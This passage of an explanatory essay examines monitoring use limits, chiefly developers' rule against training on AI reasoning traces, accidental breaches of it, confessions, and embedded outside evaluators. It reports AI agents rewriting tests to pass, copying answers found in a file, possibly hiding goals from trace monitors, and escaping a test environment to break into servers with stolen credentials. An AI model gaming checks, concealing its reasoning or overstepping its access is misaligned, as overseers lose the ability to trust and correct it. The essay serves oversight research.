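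But the log does not show whether new software is harmless. Apple has allowed itself up to 90 days to publish the software behind a new entry, so phones could rely on a version for weeks before outsiders could inspect it. Researchers might then find that it saved emails, but too late to protect the people who had sent them. The prospect of discovery would still strongly deter a company that sells its phones partly on privacy.

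Users also have to trust Apple because it designs the server chips, certifies their keys and writes the phone software that checks the log. Apple could release an update that skips the check, though researchers examine phone software closely and might catch it. Physical attacks are another risk, since researchers with access to the machines have extracted secrets from other makers' sealed processors. Apple inspects its hardware and makes it hard to steer a particular person's request to a particular server, so an attacker who compromised one machine could not easily choose a victim.

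Apple's photo scanner and Private Cloud Compute both rely on published fingerprints, but only Private Cloud Compute lets outsiders read what the fingerprints stand for. Nobody could publish the scanner's list, because the images on it are illegal to possess and criminals could use a readable list to evade detection. A monitor that looks for misuse of AI agents may have a similar problem. If its operator published every rule, a dishonest employee could learn how to evade the monitor.

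### China's split identities for AI agents

If an AI agent defrauds someone, the victim needs to find the person or company responsible. Many businesses make this possible by tying every agent to a named owner, but this also lets every service the agent uses learn who the owner is. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese national system that hides the owner's name from businesses but lets the authorities find it. The system was already built when the paper was written, and the researchers expected it to launch publicly in the third quarter of 2026.

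The system divides the information between two state agencies. A person first proves her identity, partly through a face scan, to a service run by the Ministry of Public Security. The ministry then gives a reference number for her, but not her name, to the State Information Center, a body under China's economic planning agency. The center links that number to her agent.

| Who | What they know |
|---|---|
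| Ministry of Public Security | The person's name and her reference number |
| State Information Center | The reference number and her agents |
| Businesses that deal with the agent | That a verified person or organisation stands behind it |

When the agent places an order, it can show the seller a digital credential proving that it has a verified owner. The seller keeps a record of the check. If the agent turns out to have cheated the seller, a legal authority first orders the State Information Center to hand over the agent's reference number. It then orders the ministry to match the number to a name, and only the legal authority has both pieces of information.

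A hacker who stole either agency's database would get only names or only agents, not both. A platform could not sell its customers' identities, because it would never have them. These are substantial protections against companies and dishonest staff at a single agency.

They are much weaker against the state. He and colleagues acknowledge that the separation is institutional, not cryptographic, so an authority that can compel both agencies can identify anyone. No technical control blocks an improper order. The agencies don't tell people they have been traced. Each agency may log its part of a trace, but no overseer can currently combine the two logs. An overseer who could would also be able to identify people, which is the recursive oversight problem again.

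The split is weaker still because the Ministry of Public Security, which holds the names, also runs China's police, who are likely to want many of the traces. If an investigation starts in the ministry, it needs only the reference number from the other agency. Both agencies also answer to the same government, whereas Apple's scanner required organisations under two different governments to agree on an image.

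The State Information Center can also see all of a person's agents together, because they share her reference number, and can build a profile of their activity without knowing her name. It can block her agents if authorised agencies request it. He and colleagues have not settled who may make such a request or how someone could appeal. They accept that the tracing power could spread from serious crimes to minor offences and routine surveillance, and that no technology would prevent this. Technology also could not ensure that the name is the right one, since a fraudster might pay someone else to register his agents.

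The authors work for organisations involved in the system, and He is chief executive of a company that helped develop it and owns a share of the business that runs it. This gives them an interest in presenting the system well, so the many weaknesses they report are more believable. Their claims about how well it works are harder to accept without outside checks, and they say outsiders can't reproduce the system.

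In a stronger version, several independent bodies could each hold part of a cryptographic key, so that nobody could trace an agent unless enough of them took part. He and colleagues concede that this would resist abuse better, but argue that it would require rebuilding the national identity service and that the state would probably appoint the keyholders anyway. The second point applies well beyond China, because splitting a key between several bodies achieves little if one minister can replace the heads of all of them.

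### What the operators can still change

| System | What the design prevents | What the operator can still change | Would outsiders notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's photo scanner (never launched) | Apple seeing photos from accounts below the threshold | The list, the threshold and the types of file searched | They would see that the list had changed, but not which images were new |
| Clio in research use | Analysts reading conversations | The questions, the group sizes and links to accounts | Probably only if Anthropic told them |
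| Private Cloud Compute | Staff reading requests, and courts obtaining past ones | The server software, and the phone software that checks it | Probably, though perhaps weeks later |
| China's agent identities | Businesses, or one agency alone, identifying an owner | The grounds for a trace and who may order one | Only if the authorities published rules or figures |

An operator needs to be able to change its software, if only to repair flaws, so a design that nobody could alter would soon become unsafe. The harder problem is deciding who else must agree to a change. Bluemke and colleagues call this flow governance and suggest that several parties could share control, as with a safe-deposit box that needs more than one key. In all four systems, the people being monitored have no share of that control. An employer could give its works council a share, so that managers would need the council's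 approval to run a new query on the agent logs.

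## AI agents' reasoning: keeping what monitors read out of training

The use limits in the earlier cases protected people from whoever held their data. AI developers also need to limit their own use of monitoring data, so that the monitoring keeps working. They read their models' reasoning traces to catch misconduct, and the traces may become much less useful for this if the developers also train on them. Anthropic and OpenAI have both tried to keep traces out of training, and both later found that some had been included by accident.

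A reasoning trace, or chain of thought (CoT), is the text in which a model works through a task. Suppose a company asks an agent to repair a program that fails a test, and the agent rewrites the test so that the program passes. Someone who sees only the changed file might mistake this for a clumsy repair, but the trace may contain an explicit plan to cheat. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) reports that misbehaving models often write phrases such as "Let's hack". According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), monitoring traces can work far better than monitoring actions and outputs alone.

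During training, a developer scores a model's attempts at a task, and the model becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. If the score depends on the trace, the model may learn to write traces that look good instead of ones that reflect how it reached its decision. A no-training rule therefore bars the developer from rewarding or penalising the model for its traces, but still allows the developer to read them.

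A developer that breaks this rule damages its own warning system, whether or not anyone outside finds out. So, unusually, part of the loss L in the earlier inequality doesn't depend on p. But the developer could also gain from scoring traces, since this could make them shorter and free of offensive language, and might even make the model reason more safely. The damage would probably show only later, when a monitor missed something, so a team trying to finish a model on time could easily underestimate it.

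### What developers have promised

Korbak and Balesni's paper has about 40 authors, many of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They ask developers to measure how well monitors can read their models' traces, publish the results, and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model. They do not ask for a promise never to train on traces. They think a developer might reasonably score the reasoning in training if doing so made a model much better behaved and its traces only slightly harder to monitor. They also warn that a firm commitment could rule out useful safety methods. They wrote as individuals, so the paper does not bind their employers.

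The closest thing to a cross-company commitment in 2026 seems to be a recommendation from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Its *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) advises developers, "all else equal", to "prefer not to train CoTs to 'look nice'", but adds that other considerations may override this.

Anthropic made a firmer statement in an April 2026 report on the risks of its model Claude Mythos Preview: "We do not train against any chains-of-thought or activations-based monitoring". (Activations are the numbers inside a model as it runs.) There were two exceptions. Anthropic trained the model on some example transcripts that had been screened by filters able to read reasoning traces, and a technical error exposed traces to the code that calculates rewards.

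OpenAI's researchers write more often about the value of traces than about a rule on their use. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) call the ability to monitor traces an important part of the company's safety strategy in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) mentions "cross-company work" on OpenAI's commitments to preserve that ability, but no binding joint text appears to have followed by early December 2026.

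| Statement | What it covers | Room for exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak and colleagues, July 2025 | Measuring and publishing how readable traces are to monitors | Developers may accept less readable traces for a large gain in safety |
| Frontier Model Forum, January 2026 | A preference against training traces to look nice | Applies "all else equal" |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | How it trained one model | Two, both disclosed |

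Such cautious wording makes sense because researchers don't yet know how much harm training on traces does, or whether the benefits of some version of it might outweigh the harm. But "all else equal" is a weak limit for a company choosing between two versions of a product, because the versions will nearly always differ in something else. A developer could fully follow the Forum's recommendation and still train on traces whenever it found a good enough reason.

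### When a monitor finds something

Developers read traces to find problems they can fix, and this blurs the edge of the no-training rule. Suppose a monitor flags an agent that found the answers to a task in a forgotten file and copied them. The developer could lower the agent's score whenever its trace mentions the file, but the rule forbids this because the agent might learn to stop mentioning the file. The developer could instead delete the file, which removes the chance to copy the answers without penalizing the trace.

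The second remedy is much better, but it also has a drawback. Korbak and colleagues note that if a developer patches its training tasks after every alarm, over many runs, it may gradually favour models that cause fewer alarms, and some of those may do so only because their reasoning is harder to read.

Anthropic acknowledges that its monitors' findings influence training indirectly, and tries to contain the effect by keeping three sets of data apart.

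1. Its monitors and audits find a problem. Anthropic never trains against these monitors or adjusts a remedy until they stop reporting the problem.
2. Staff build a simple, fixed test that recreates the problem, and use that test to compare remedies.
3. They train the model on a third set of examples, which differ from those in the test.

If the monitors then flag fewer problems, this is better evidence that the model has improved, because Anthropic did not tune the remedy to reduce what they flag. The company has also left some unwanted behaviour uncorrected because it didn't understand the cause well enough to fix it in a principled way. It is giving up a quick fix to keep its monitors trustworthy, and any real limit on how monitoring outputs are used requires this kind of sacrifice.

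### How traces reached the reward anyway

The breaches that developers have disclosed were mostly mistakes.

| Model | Share of training affected | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Not stated | Anthropic was unclear about whether it wanted to avoid training on traces |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Less than 0.01 percent of samples, mostly near the end | A technical error exposed traces |
| Claude Mythos Preview (also Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6) | About 8 percent of Mythos Preview's attempts at tasks | Another error let reward code read traces |
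| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.5 percent of attempts | Models that graded the attempts could read traces |

The error behind the 8 percent figure affected office tasks, tasks done by operating a computer through its screen, and a small group of science and mathematics tasks. In some cases the exposed reasoning went to models trained to score answers by human preference, so it could have raised or lowered the reward. Anthropic doesn't know whether this changed how Mythos Preview reasons, but thinks some effect is plausible.

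*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, from the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, criticises Anthropic for letting the same kind of mistake happen again. Redwood guesses that many teams were building training tasks separately and nobody was responsible for keeping reasoning traces out of all of them. It also concedes that Anthropic's safety case relied little on traces, so protecting them was not among the company's top priorities.

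The inequality describes a holder deciding whether to break its promise, but here nobody seems to have chosen to break it. The closest parallel is the FBI's old search system, which included intercepted messages in every search unless the user opted out. In both cases C was close to zero or negative, because the forbidden use happened by default or through a small slip, which good intentions did not prevent.

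Checking for such errors can take little work. Redwood Research suggests drawing 100 random samples of exactly what the reward code receives and having someone look for reasoning traces. If 8 percent of samples contain one, the chance that all 100 are clean is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about one in 4,200. At the 1.5 percent that OpenAI disclosed, the same check would find the error about 78 percent of the time. At 0.01 percent, the chance falls to about 1 percent, and a developer would need roughly 30,000 samples for a 95 percent chance of finding it.

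In a second test, which works on a larger scale, the developer changes only the trace of a finished attempt and recalculates the reward. If the reward changes by more than its usual random variation, the reward code is using the trace. Few of the other use limits have a test this direct. For example, nobody can rerun a layoff with altered keystroke data to see whether a different employee loses her job.

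Redwood estimated that someone could have noticed the larger error in a few hours, and that building a fairly reliable process for catching faulty tasks would have taken a couple of person-weeks. These are an outsider's guesses, but even if they are several times too low, the work involved is tiny compared with training a leading model.

In the same post, Redwood applauded OpenAI for "seemingly succeeding" in keeping its own traces out of training. OpenAI then disclosed that it hadn't entirely succeeded. Its staff had built a system that automatically detects training on traces, run it over past training, and found graders that had access to traces when they shouldn't have. Redwood's researchers follow these companies unusually closely, and one of them had heard that people at OpenAI were working hard on the problem. If they couldn't tell that some traces had reached graders, p was low for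 everyone outside OpenAI.

### Did the accidents do any damage?

OpenAI concluded that its mistake probably had little effect. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, the main evidence is that access to the traces had no easily measured effect on graders' scores, and that OpenAI's measure of how well monitors can read a model stayed fairly constant over the affected part of training. OpenAI also repeated the training of a related model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found that measure unaffected, but it did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

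Redwood mostly agreed, and its reviewer estimated that the evidence removed about 80 percent of the extra worry the news would have caused. But these measurements could still miss a narrow effect. Suppose a model mentioned a worrying goal in one of every thousand affected attempts, and the grader lowered its score only in those cases. With 1.5 percent of attempts affected, that would be 15 in every million attempts, and graders' average scores would barely change. A large training run might still contain enough of these cases to teach the model to leave such goals out of its trace. The general measure could stay the same because the rest of the trace would be as readable as before.

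The reviewer estimated around a 3 percent chance that the training had made the models suppress worrying statements of this kind. If it had, a monitor would probably still catch a harmful action, because the model would still have to plan it. But the suppression would remove early evidence about the model's goals.

To judge how likely this is, an outsider would need to know how much training took place, which OpenAI treats as commercially sensitive. Before publishing, OpenAI showed Redwood a draft and added answers to Redwood's most important questions. Still, the reviewer wrote that the case would not convince someone who assumed that OpenAI was reporting selectively, a limitation shared by most companies' evidence about their own promises.

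The no-training rule may also protect less than its supporters hope. Developers often train new models partly on text from older ones, so a new model can pick up habits from a predecessor whose traces were scored. Anthropic reports one such influence that goes back several generations, to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Training on answers can also affect traces, since the same network writes both. Redwood Research suspects that these effects could matter more than the accidents, and warns activists and company staff against focusing too much on the rule.

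### Why not publish the traces?

Publicity exposed the misuse of Flock's cameras, but publishing AI agents' reasoning traces could do harm. If users could read every trace, a developer would face pressure to remove rude, alarming or legally awkward passages, and the obvious way to do that is to train on the traces. The Frontier Model Forum therefore refrains from recommending that companies publish them. Korbak and colleagues see the same danger but also see value in letting users report problems, so they make no recommendation either way.

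This argument would also suit a company with something to hide. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, a 2026 paper, proposes a compromise in which developers give outside researchers access to traces and publish four measurements: whether the traces read naturally, whether they reflect the model's actual reasoning, how well monitors detect misconduct, and how much the traces help them do so. An audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind found that none of them reported all four. Each measurement was reported by at least one of the three, however, so each is evidently feasible for at least one developer.

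These figures would show whether traces were becoming less informative, but not why. A developer could keep the no-training rule and still see its scores fall because, for example, a new model design does more of its reasoning without writing it down. Someone has to inspect the training to find out whether the developer kept its promise.

### Confessions: a separate reward for honesty

OpenAI has also tried asking models to report on themselves. In a method it calls confessions, published in late 2025, the model first answers a request, then writes a second text that lists the instructions it was supposed to follow and states whether it followed them. A separate grader scores the confession only for honesty, and the confession does not affect the score of the original answer.

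A hypothetical example shows why the separation matters. An agent cheats on a programming task, and its answer earns 10 points because the grader doesn't notice. Admitting the cheating earns another 5 points and denying it earns no more, so the agent does better by admitting it. If OpenAI took back the 10 points after an admission, the agent would lose 10 points and gain only 5, so training would favour denial.

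A rule against using a model's confessions to score its answers protects a record that the model writes deliberately, much as NASA keeps pilots' reports away from the agency that could punish them. The developer will be tempted to break the rule, because confessions identify the answers that deserve lower scores. Using a few thousand confessions to correct those scores might improve the next model's behaviour while teaching it that admitting faults leads to lower scores.

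In OpenAI's experiments, a model that had misbehaved usually admitted it, and training made its confessions modestly more honest. But confessions don't stop misconduct, since the agent in the example keeps its 10 points. A model also can't confess to a mistake it doesn't know it made. And the grader has to recognise an honest confession, or it will reward one that only sounds honest. OpenAI presented the method as an early demonstration, so it is better seen as adding to monitoring than replacing it.

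A pilot has to believe NASA's promise before she sends in a report. Models have not needed to believe anything for the no-training rule to work, because training changes them through rewards, not company announcements. This may change. Korbak and colleagues point out that a model might learn from its training or instructions that someone monitors its traces, and might then write less openly even though no developer had ever penalised it. They list this as a question for research. A promise not to train on such a model's traces would help only if the model had some reason to trust it, and it is unclear what proof a developer could offer.

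### Evaluators inside the companies

Until recently, outside evaluators usually tested a model when it was nearly ready for release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late to catch many serious problems. The argument applies strongly to the no-training rule. A finished model's traces may look harmless because it had nothing bad to report, or because training discouraged it from reporting. An evaluator who can see the training code and records has a much better chance of telling which.

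In September 2026 Anthropic promised stronger outside assessment. It also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. A month later, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and can publish its findings without a company veto.

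In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised outsiders "employee level" access. The pilot that followed in November appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations, each with a defined task.

| Evaluator | Scope at OpenAI |
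|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people for four months, examining whether training encourages models to undermine human control and whether their reasoning would reveal it |
| METR | Misconduct in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far, including failures that its own monitors may have missed |
| Transluce | Six weeks on site, reviewing how well OpenAI's tests capture behaviour such as deception |
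| Goodfire | Analysis of what happens inside models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations and the fact that OpenAI acted voluntarily. He also argues that the pilot falls short of Altman's pledge and that OpenAI's announcement did not mention the pledge. He hopes the company will expand the pilot into fuller access. OpenAI calls the pilot a first phase, so it may do this, but Altman promised employee-level access and OpenAI has not yet delivered it.

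Apollo's part of the pilot comes closest to an audit of the no-training rule. Its team can see selected training data, records of how OpenAI intervened in training, and models saved at different stages. If it also had the reward code, it could run the test of changing a trace and recalculating the reward. METR's access to a single run is useful but narrower. Even if no traces reached the reward in that run, they could have in another, since they did in only some of OpenAI's earlier training.

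### What evaluators may publish

Each company can keep some of what its evaluators see out of their reports. METR's first assessment under the new arrangement at Anthropic, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research, not whether the company trained on traces. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers advance faster.

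METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether any finding depended heavily on it. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know how much of the assessment they have to take on trust, which is better than a report with undisclosed omissions, but they still can't check METR's reasoning. Redactions might be less of a problem for an audit of the no-training rule, because a sentence such as "we found no traces in the reward code of these five runs" would reveal very little to a competitor.

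Apollo has similar rights at OpenAI. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the freedom to explain the conditions and limits of its work essential. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but may not ask for removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Under a stricter condition that Mowshowitz also quotes, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently.

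Suppose an engineer mentions to an Apollo evaluator that a grader read traces for two weeks in the spring. If the training records confirm this, Apollo can report it, subject to redactions. If the records are missing or unclear, Apollo has to ask OpenAI to confirm a remark that embarrasses OpenAI. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may publish the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but may not publish the remark. The condition has a legitimate purpose, since an employee can be wrong or repeat gossip, and a published report would give the mistake authority. But it also makes an evaluator depend heavily on written records, which the company keeps.

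### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Shortly before the pilot began, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. All three had co-written the 2025 paper on monitoring traces, with Korbak and Balesni as lead authors. None of them worked at OpenAI when it appeared.

The dismissals followed a serious incident. According to ABC News, OpenAI revealed in July that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into servers at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR investigated at OpenAI's request and published a detailed report in late August. Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI, and Balesni also worked on the company's own investigation (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). Wang managed programmes on the safety team.

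OpenAI said the three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and called this a "breach of trust". It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several violations. It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out. It has not disclosed what information was involved or what each person did with it.

The researchers dispute this in a joint letter and in separate posts.

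- Korbak says OpenAI told him, verbally and not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job.
- Wang says OpenAI told her that she had opened an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her access for recruiting, and she had asked its IT staff to remove the access when she no longer needed it, but they hadn't done so.
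- Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. The letter adds that he had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them in his work with other companies.

The letter also denies that the three had leaked concerns about monitoring OpenAI's Astra model to The Information, a technology news site. It urges OpenAI to preserve its ability to monitor its models and keep its promise to admit outside evaluators.

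The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to. Someone can break a confidentiality rule while doing safety work, and a company can enforce a real rule more eagerly against employees it finds inconvenient. The reporting does not establish whether any of the three broke a policy, whether other staff had done the same and kept their jobs, or whether Korbak's contact with METR was the true reason. It also gives no evidence that OpenAI dismissed them to hide training on traces.

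It is also unclear what records OpenAI used against them. If Wang's account of the stated reason is right, the company may have relied on an access log for its email system. Investigating improper access is a normal use of such a log, unlike the use of recordings that Meta's employees allege. But without seeing the log and the request Wang says she made to the IT staff, an outsider can't tell whether an employee was snooping or just had access that nobody switched off.

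The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a reason to stop working with METR or to give outside auditors much less access. OpenAI has not stopped working with METR, which it included in the November pilot. The effect on auditors' access is harder to judge, because the pilot offers less access than Altman promised but more than most evaluators had a year earlier.

The letter also warns that the dismissals have made remaining staff afraid to speak. Nobody has measured this effect, but the risk is greatest for the kind of question the no-training rule raises. An evaluator who finds an ambiguous entry in a training record will want to ask the engineer who wrote the code, and that engineer now has some reason to let a manager answer instead.
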